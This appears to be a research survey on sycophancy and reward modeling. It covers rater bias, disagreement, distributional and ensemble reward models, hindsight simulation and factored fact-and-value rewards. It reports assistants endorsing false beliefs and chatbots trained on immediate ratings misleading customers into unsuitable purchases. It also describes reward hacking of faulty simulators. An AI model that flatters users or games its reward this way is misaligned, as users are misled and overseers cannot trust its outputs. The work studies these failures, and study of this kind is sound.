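Even a slight bias can matter, because training amplifies it. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an assistant endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. After training with β = 10, the assistant will endorse the belief 65% of the time. If the scores favour the correction, training makes endorsement rarer. The researchers saw both effects when they had a reward model pick the best of several replies.

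One proposed remedy is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. To apply it, developers need to know which beliefs are false, which is a question about the world that the raters may have got wrong.

The bias in the human ratings looks smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much replies agreed with users in three public datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot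 Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

This counts against the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. But a reward model can also learn to favor agreement from well-judged ratings. If most users in the data are right, agreement will predict high ratings, and the model may go on rewarding it when the user is wrong.

### Is the mistake about wants or about facts?

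A rater who shares the user's misconception will pick the false reply by mistake, but a rater who knows the truth may also pick it because it is supportive. The two comparisons look the same, even though better information would change only the first rater's choice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia raise both possibilities. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its large gap on false moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a real test.

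The same question arises about the trained assistant, which may agree to please the user or because it takes the user's belief as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these explanations in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer and added a claim supporting a wrong option. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer. In another, they told it that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user could not respond. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which one would not expect from an assistant trying to please the user.

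Claims from apparently reliable sources also changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often. Much of the apparent sycophancy on factual questions therefore seems to come from misjudging how much the user knows rather than what the user wants.

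The models still deferred somewhat to the user, following an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same contrast to measure sycophancy, first adding a third party's belief to the prompt and then attributing that belief to the user. The test with the private grader is also limited, because an assistant that learned to agree because agreeing had earned approval might keep doing so when nobody is there to approve.

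If the fault lies in how an assistant weighs evidence, making it more stubborn is a poor fix. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But half of the suggestions were correct, and when they came from a trusted source, Opus still adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet. When the researchers switched off 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two smaller open models, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

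These findings concern facts, and the researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism makes models overpraise a user's work or endorse a user's moral views. Someone who shares a poem may want encouragement, so an assistant that offers it is not always misreading them. Factual sycophancy may not have a single mechanism either. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a stated opinion biases the model's search for an answer, while a bare "Are you sure?" works through different internal components that suppress the original answer.

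Sycophancy also has causes that have little to do with what human raters believed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that generated its training comparisons, even though no single example is sycophantic. When a language model stands in for the rater, the written criteria also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model trained with criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down.

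They found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A profile can help an assistant work out what someone wants, but it isn't evidence that the evening flight is direct.

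## What does disagreement between raters tell a reward model?

False beliefs are only one reason raters disagree. Suppose many raters compare two replies from the travel assistant, A and B, and 60% prefer A. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this split by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This difference is the same whatever caused the split, but what the developer should do depends on the cause.

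| Cause of the split | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference with random slips | A and B differ only in wording | Accept the small lead |
| Two groups with opposed tastes | A is brief and B is detailed | Learn which users want which |
| A factual error shared by many raters | A wrongly calls the evening flight direct, and B mentions the stop in Madrid | Check the timetable and reward B |
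| A prompt read in two ways | The user wants "a later flight"; A offers this evening and B offers tomorrow | Reward a reply that asks which day the user means |

Opposed tastes and ambiguous prompts both create uncertainty about intent. The assistant needs to learn what this user generally likes in the first case, and what this one request means in the second. The factual error concerns the world, since all the raters want an accurate reply and 60% are wrong about which one it is. Random slips are errors in measuring a preference that everybody shares, so they fit neither category, and they average out over enough ratings.

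More ratings of the same kind won't reveal the cause of a 60–40 split, because they only measure the split more precisely. Showing raters the same pair again can help. If every rater has a 60% chance of picking A each time, a rater will repeat their first answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Raters with settled tastes or a settled false belief will nearly always repeat it. Showing everyone the timetable separates these two groups, because only the mistaken raters have a reason to switch. Rewording the request as "a later flight this evening" would test for ambiguity.

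### Why real raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of replies. Raters disagreed in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them into ten causes, often giving one disagreement several. Six causes reached 20% in at least one dataset:

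| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of this looks like disagreement about what makes a good reply, which counts against the common practice of training on the majority's choice and treating the rest as noise. But the samples were small, the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, and nobody asked the raters for their reasons. Someone who picks the longer reply may like detail, or may believe that length shows the writer knows the subject. Leaving out slight preferences probably removed many random slips, and comparing raters who disagree can't reveal a mistake that every rater made.

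Language models used in place of human raters tend to hide these disagreements. On MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a preference (73.1%). On underspecified prompts, replies that asked for clarification scored 6.94 out of 10 on average, while replies that covered several readings scored 8.48. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to avoid asking questions, even when a question is the best reply.

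### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be who the rater is, which criteria they apply, or something only they can see. Given hidden context z, reply a is worth u(a, z), but the reward model has to give it a single score r(a) whatever z is.

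They prove that the resulting ranking follows the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here N is the number of replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each reply any score. Training stops improving the fit when, for every reply a:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

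σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the left side is how often the model expects a to win, and the right side is how often it does win. A reply with a higher score always has a higher expected number of wins. The ranking by score must therefore match the ranking by actual wins, which is the Borda count.

With only two replies, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point, 40% prefer B by 10 points, and everyone picks the reply they prefer. The reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B, but B's average utility is 3.4 points higher than A's, since 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

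No other way of processing the same comparisons would reliably get this right. If the minority preferred B by only 1 point, the raters would make exactly the same choices, but A's average utility would be 0.2 higher than B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Asking for numerical scores would recover it only if raters used the same scale, and as with the two columns of the flight table, nothing guarantees that they do.

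Raters' random mistakes can help a reward model account for how strongly they prefer an option, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would show only which option they preferred. If 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point, 40% prefer B by 10, and each chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the first group will pick A 73% of the time and the second will almost always pick B. A will then win only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model will rank B first.

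In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grants. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to strong preferences can also be useful, since it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating.

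Adding a reply can also change the result. Suppose the majority ranks three replies A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Members of the majority could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

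The reward model ranks replies by average utility when hidden context affects every reply in the same random way. This is roughly true of raters' accidental mistakes, but not of opposed tastes or a false belief about one particular flight.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each reply, a method they call *distributional preference learning*. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply and treats scores as normally distributed:

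P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. For a whole dataset, r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + mean of s²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies themselves rather than from hidden context.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Mixing the two sets without saying which is which creates hidden context on purpose. The researchers then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. In this table, the first two columns of results are for ordinary reward models and r² is for the version with a mean and a standard deviation:

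| Training data | Harmful reply scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The drop in r² shows that the method can detect mixed criteria without labels for them. To use this information, the researchers scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. For the distributional model with fixed score levels, this cut the share of harmful replies that scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. With average scores, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model, so the gain came from using the low percentile.

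Caution is appropriate for jailbreaks because harmlessness should usually take priority there. If raters disagree about length, the same caution favours whatever nobody strongly dislikes, but it would be better to find out what the user wants. The spread shows that raters disagree about a reply but not why they disagree, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the disputed cases themselves.

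Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise replies that divide people, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, Bradley-Terry models scored at most 0.46, even when trained on every rater's choice. A model that predicts a mean and a variance scored 0.615, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for a single reply.

The size of the spread is also hard to determine from comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A 60/40 split fits a lead of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1, or a lead of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10, so mild and strong preferences can produce the same split. r² is a ratio, so this scaling doesn't affect it.

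Their remedy is to add two coarse labels per reply, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2, and a reply clears them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

With labels from a language model, this raised the accuracy of a small reward model trained on MultiPref to 80.4% on one benchmark, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On another benchmark, it scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The extra labels came from a stronger model or another reward model rather than from the raters, so they may have improved accuracy simply by adding information. The spread may also partly reflect how hard the judge's verdicts are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

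### What label-noise corrections and ensembles measure

Developers have other ways to deal with unreliable ratings. If 1,000 raters compared A and B and 60% chose A, these would give:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | A leads by 0.41 |
| Conservative DPO, assuming 20% of labels are wrong | A leads by 0.24 |
| Robust DPO, assuming 20% of labels are wrong | A leads by 0.69 |
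| Ensemble trained on resampled ratings | A leads by 0.41, with a spread of about 0.06 |

Every number in the table would be the same for all four causes of the split.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round. If L is the usual loss for a comparison and L′ is the loss with the two replies swapped, their corrected loss is:

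((1 − ε) L − ε L′) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, robust DPO's loss equals the loss on the correct labels. An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses (1 − ε) L + ε L′ instead, which makes the model less confident. Both methods are reasonable if the disagreement comes from random slips. If the raters have opposed tastes, robust DPO treats part of the minority's taste as error. If most of them wrongly believe that the flight is direct, robust DPO increases the false reply's lead. Neither method can put B ahead as long as ε is below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, which won't reveal a shared error if the held-out ratings contain it too.

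Some methods allow for more complicated mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers labels biased by position, as when raters favour whichever reply comes first, but not errors about what the replies say. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets raters' reliability vary with context and even become negative, meaning that they tend to pick the worse reply. It still assumes one true reward for everyone, so it can class people with minority tastes as unreliable or even hostile.

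*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, based on how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen reply. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next best method won 55.5%. But it barely detects disagreement between raters. On MultiPref, the average weight it gave to "tie" was 0.081 when raters were unanimous and 0.090 when they were divided.

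Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may mislead when the model and its starting point share systematic errors. If most raters wrongly believe the flight is direct, the model will probably learn to agree with them, and the method may then reverse the labels of the raters who were right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found in simulations that the method flagged nearly every reversed label, but 63–70% of the labels it flagged were correct.

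An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds or different samples of the data. Developers use the spread of its scores as a measure of uncertainty. If each member trains on a resample of n ratings, the spread in A's lead will be about 1 / √(n × 0.6 × 0.4), which is 0.65 with 10 ratings and 0.06 with 1,000. More ratings shrink the spread towards zero even though the raters remain split 60/40, so the spread measures how scarce the data is rather than how much the raters' values differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, makes the same distinction between ensembles, which measure uncertainty from limited feedback, and models that output a variance, which measure noise in the labels.

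Ensembles help when data is scarce or errors are random. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that they almost always outperformed a single reward model, including when 25% of labels were noisy. They are less reliable when their members make the same mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, perhaps because its members all started from the same language model.

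In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues addressed this by pretraining five separate models. When they used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, the picks from these more varied ensembles beat the untuned model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors remained. After training on an ensemble's scores, an assistant wrote about half its replies as lists, though only about 8% of the replies in the rating data were lists. Summaries also doubled in length. The ensemble members all scored these habits highly, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the errors.

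*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble of reward models approaches training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, the ensemble converges on the biased reward instead. A factual error in the ratings creates such a bias because every member learns from the same mistaken choices.

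Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, estimates data scarcity from an ensemble and rater disagreement from the variance among simulated raters, then uses both to discount the reward. This greatly reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in simple simulated tasks. But merging the two estimates loses a useful distinction, because a system should collect more ratings when data is scarce and ask the user when raters' tastes conflict.

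The method also assumes that rewards can be badly wrong only where at least one of the two uncertainties is high. Suppose every rater wrongly believes that the evening flight is direct. The raters agree, and with enough ratings the ensemble's predictions do too, so the false reply keeps almost its full reward. Checking the timetable would expose the error, but none of these methods includes that check.

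## Can a reward model be built from separate estimates of facts and preferences?

Checking the timetable can improve a reward model only if the model has somewhere to put the answer. An ordinary reward model doesn't, because ratings of replies merge what raters believe with what they value. A developer could instead train one model to predict what each reply leads to, and another to predict how much people value each result. A reply's score would then be:

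Score(y) = Σₒ P(o | x, y) · V(o)

Here x is the request, y is the reply and o is an outcome. This is the expected-utility formula with the reply as the act. If the developer is unsure what the user wants, V(o) becomes V(o; θ).

Suppose the timetable confirms that the evening flight stops in Madrid. A reply that calls the flight direct scores 2, because the user discovers the stop on board. An honest reply that mentions the stop and offers tomorrow morning's direct flight scores 6.5, because half of users accept the stop, which is worth 6, and half wait, which is worth 7. But a rater who is 90% sure that the evening flight is direct, and who values a direct flight tonight at 10, would give the false reply 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

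If the airline later drops the stop, the developer can update P and keep V. An ordinary reward model would need new ratings.

### Training the two parts

To train P, the developer records each request x, the reply y and the outcome o, such as which flight the user took and when it landed. The usual loss is −log P(o | x, y) for the outcome that occurred, which is 0.11 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, regardless of what anyone thinks of the reply. But the records cover only replies that some assistant gave, and some outcomes take months to appear. P must also predict what users will do after reading a reply, which is much harder than looking up a flight in a timetable.

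V is trained on raters' comparisons of outcomes, with a loss of −log σ(V(o₁) − V(o₂)) when they prefer o₁. One description of an outcome might be "The traveller had to stop in Madrid without expecting to, and got home at eleven." Raters shouldn't see the assistant's reply that led to the outcome, since persuasive wording could sway them. The description also has to include whatever they would otherwise guess. If it ends with "the traveller boarded the evening flight", raters must guess the rest, and their beliefs about timetables affect V. The description should also mention any lie the assistant told, because many people mind being lied to even when it changes nothing else.

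The developer scores a new reply by sampling outcomes from P, valuing each with V and taking the average. This requires V to measure how much better one outcome is than another, because two sets of scores can rank outcomes in the same order and still lead to different choices, as in the umbrella example.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how much can be lost when training data only rank responses. It treats a language model as choosing among strategies it already has, without always knowing which one suits a given request. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, training for some goals falls short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

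One remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections the same weight. They collected more than 25,000 judgements of w, the amount a rater would pay to get reply y′ instead of y, and trained a reward model r on the squared error (r(y′) − r(y) − w)². Raters reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing between replies. On held-out judgements, this model had 56% lower error than a model trained on choices, though part of the gap may arise because the second model's scores are not scaled to money.

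The payments were hypothetical. The raters were also pricing replies, so their amounts still depended on what they believed about each reply. The factored design would need them to price outcomes instead. Raters could also choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with stated odds, which would show how strong their preferences are without relying on their own estimates of the odds.

### Rating with hindsight

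Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a simpler way to keep raters' predictions out of their ratings. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a *world model*, which predicts what happens next, simulates the result of a conversation before anyone rates it. They contrast two values:

Foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z; θ)

Hindsight value = Σₛ P_W(s) · EU(s, z; θ)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, and EU is the expected utility if s is true and the user acts as someone in state z would. The foresight value weights the possible states of the world by the user's beliefs, b, which the assistant has just influenced. The hindsight value weights them by the world model's probabilities, P_W. The developer can keep the conversation from influencing these probabilities by leaving it out of the world model's prompt.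 The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value because it determines what the user does.

For example, suppose a shop's chatbot convinces a customer who wants an 8K television that a 4K set is 8K. An 8K set is worth 1 to the customer and a 4K set is worth −1. If the customer is 95% sure of the chatbot's claim, the foresight value of buying the set is 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set is actually 4K.

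Liang and colleagues built three tasks of this sort: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, the chatbot could see a table of three options that the user could not. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the user, simulated the outcome and chose which of two conversations it preferred. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

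As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. These are the final results for the smaller chatbot in the shopping task, trained with PPO, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
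| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to leave without buying. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set whose listing gave no resolution. The hindsight version recommended a $1,438 set that was 8K.

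The researchers then had 200 people shop using pre-written replies from one of two 8-billion-parameter chatbots, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service out of five, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
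|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although most people who bought through one of them ended up wanting a refund. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated customers. But the researchers had assigned the participants' requirements, such as 8K resolution, so the study shows that hindsight removes a false belief about the product, not that the method can learn what somebody wants.

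Hindsight simulation also only partly separates facts from preferences. Facts enter when the rater judges a conversation, but the PPO version then trains an ordinary reward model that gives each conversation one score. If the shop's stock changes, the developer can't update the facts in that score separately from the preferences.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that a simulation of N steps can miss at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 20 steps can miss up to 1.1 of a possible total discounted reward of 10.

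### Can an assistant exploit a faulty simulator?

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model are independent of what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. They are right that a chatbot can't cause a simulator to make a false prediction if the simulator never receives the conversation, but an assistant can still benefit from an error it didn't cause.

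Suppose a simulator gives one airline a 90% chance of arriving on time when the real figure is 50%, and correctly gives another 80%. If arriving on time is worth 10 points, training will favour the first airline, because its estimated value is 9 and the second's is 8, even though the first's true value is only 5. This can happen without the assistant deceiving anyone, and even if the simulator's errors average zero. If ten flights are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the flight that looks best will, on average, look about 1.5 points better than it is.

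Work on other agents treats this as a problem. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trains one model to predict consequences and another to value them, and acknowledges that prediction errors can bias training. Its world model also makes a single prediction, which can't represent uncertainty about what will happen. *RENEW* (2026) uses human comparisons to repair world models that agents have learned to exploit. That could help, but the comparisons can also introduce people's mistaken beliefs into P.

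Utility fell only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.12, when the chatbot's own model did the simulating, which is mildly reassuring. But it is much easier to simulate accurately whether a television is 8K than whether a career change will make someone happy.

An assistant can also exploit what the simulation leaves out. In the main experiments, raters learned only about the item the customer had bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it and never found out that a $770 model had them too. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals every option's details, which would expose this mistake, but outside a simulated shop nobody has a complete list of the user's alternatives.

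Rating a single outcome also rewards luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that training on results alone reinforces a lucky success as much as a well-judged one. If an assistant books a flight without checking for seats and one happens to be available, the outcome looks the same as if it had checked. Averaging over many simulated outcomes corrects the score, but it doesn't teach the assistant how confident it should have been.

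Nearly all the raters in these experiments were simulated too. To check the simulated raters, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The large Llama agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all 10, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement about shops is limited evidence, because a rater that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all 10 scenarios about once in 20 attempts. A majority vote also hides differences between individuals. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable and still fail to reproduce that user's behaviour.

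### Adding a correctness score

Another approach keeps the ordinary preference score and adds a separate check of the facts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, score a reply as:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the score from a reward model trained on preferences, and each aᵢ is the result of a check. A language model first selects the checks to run for each request. The factual check finds claims on which two replies differ, gathers evidence and scores each reply between 0 and 1. Another check writes and runs short programs to test explicit instructions, such as a word limit. In the experiments, every weight was 1.

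When GPT-4o mini checked the facts, the system picked the better reply 72.5% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. When the researchers replaced the factual check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. The improvement therefore came more from the checking procedure than from adding a second model's judgment.

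The combined score also gave better training results. A small model answered 54.8% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. After DPO training on its own replies, it answered 51.6% correctly when the preference model ranked the replies and 55.3% when the combined score was used instead.

Giving the factual check a search engine lowered overall accuracy to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may have caused the drop. Without search, the check relies on what the language model learned in training, which may be enough for general knowledge but not for checking whether tonight's flight has seats.

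Adding the preference and accuracy scores loses information. Suppose a false reply gets 2.0 for preference and 0 for accuracy, while a true one gets 0.8 and 1. The false reply wins by 2.0 to 1.8, and someone who sees only the totals can't tell that it failed the factual check. Raising the weight on accuracy would fix this case, but no fixed weight suits every error, because naming the wrong airport can ruin a trip while naming the wrong type of aircraft rarely matters. The factored design handles this by valuing what happens after a reply, so each error counts according to its consequences.

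The preference score also still reflects the rater's false beliefs, so the factual check has to outweigh that error when the two are added. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same problem. It adds a weighted prediction of human ratings to the reward from the environment, partly because people may prefer actions that fit their beliefs. If such a belief is false, the sum rewards the agent for acting on it.

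*RecRM-Bench* (2026), a paper on systems that recommend products, keeps more of the information by training a separate model to list the places where a reply contradicts the results from the system's tools or general knowledge. A developer could then judge how serious each contradiction is before computing a score.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a factored reward. Its system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn observations into a list of objects and their attributes, such as a mug that is hot and on the table. It describes the goal in the same form, and the reward is the similarity between the two descriptions. Reward models trained on one type of task had 138% more error on new types. StateFactory needs no such training, and its error was 8% lower than that of a language model asked to judge progress directly.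 It also helped agents complete more tasks in simulated households and science experiments.

These goals were written instructions such as "put a hot mug in cabinet", so the system didn't have to learn anyone's values. Its two descriptions are also not independent, because it uses the goal to decide which facts to record. Similarity is a crude measure of value, too. StateFactory averages it over an object's attributes, so a ticket for the right day but the wrong city could get half the full score.

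### Do people value the things a machine models?

The factored formula uses the same outcomes, o, in both P and V, which assumes that people value things that appear in the machine's world model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that this assumption can fail because people's values depend on *latent variables* in their own models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe. People care about friends and trees, not about the light reaching their eyes or the positions of atoms. They also care about how these things really are. Someone can want a missing friend to be happy, not just to believe it, even if they will never find out.

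Some of the variables people value have no counterpart in reality, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example. A machine that predicts outcomes with such a person's model of the world may predict them wrongly, but if it uses a better model without ghosts, the person's values may be undefined.

The problem also affects the instruction to describe outcomes in full, because somebody has to decide what to include. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks a person to rank pictures of possible worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only when the killing is visible, so the AI may learn that the person mainly wants the killing kept out of the news.

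Many mismatches are milder. Airlines may call a flight "direct" if it keeps one flight number, even if it stops on the way, but most passengers use the word to mean nonstop. An assistant can translate between the two meanings by looking at the route. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a general version of this for an agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent looks for a function φ that maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, chosen to make the two models' predictions as similar as possible. It then scores each new state o by U(φ(o)). This works less well when the old model was badly wrong, as the ghost believer's is.

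Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. One agent's variable is certain to be a function of the other's if it meets two conditions:

- given the variable, the observations are independent of one another;
- each observation is enough on its own to determine the variable.

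The temperature of a gas is an example. Measurements of widely separated parts of the gas all give the same temperature, and once it is known, one part gives no more information about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that without further assumptions, no other variables come with this guarantee, and that the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

Such variables don't always exist, and it is hard to see what they would be for "a relaxing journey". The theorem also assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, so it can help when a person and a machine divide up the world differently, but not when the person is mistaken about the observations being predicted. Still, Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn new words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. This suggests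 that translation will often work in practice.

Another reply is to learn values over features that people already recognise. In Lang and Forré's model, what happened is worth the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it:

G = Σ_ω λ_ω · R_ω

λ_ω is how strongly feature ω is present, and R_ω is how much the person likes it. A rating uses the same R_ω but replaces λ_ω with ε_ω, the strength the rater believes the feature has. Suppose getting home tonight is worth 6 to a rater and avoiding a stop is worth 3. A rater who thinks the evening flight is direct gives it 9. A developer who knows about this belief can credit the 9 to a direct flight tonight, compare it with the rating of a flight the rater knew would stop, and work out that the actual flight is worth 6.

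Separate estimates also help when raters can't judge a feature themselves. Someone may know how much they value a correct proof without being able to tell whether a proof is correct, and a proof checker can check that for them.

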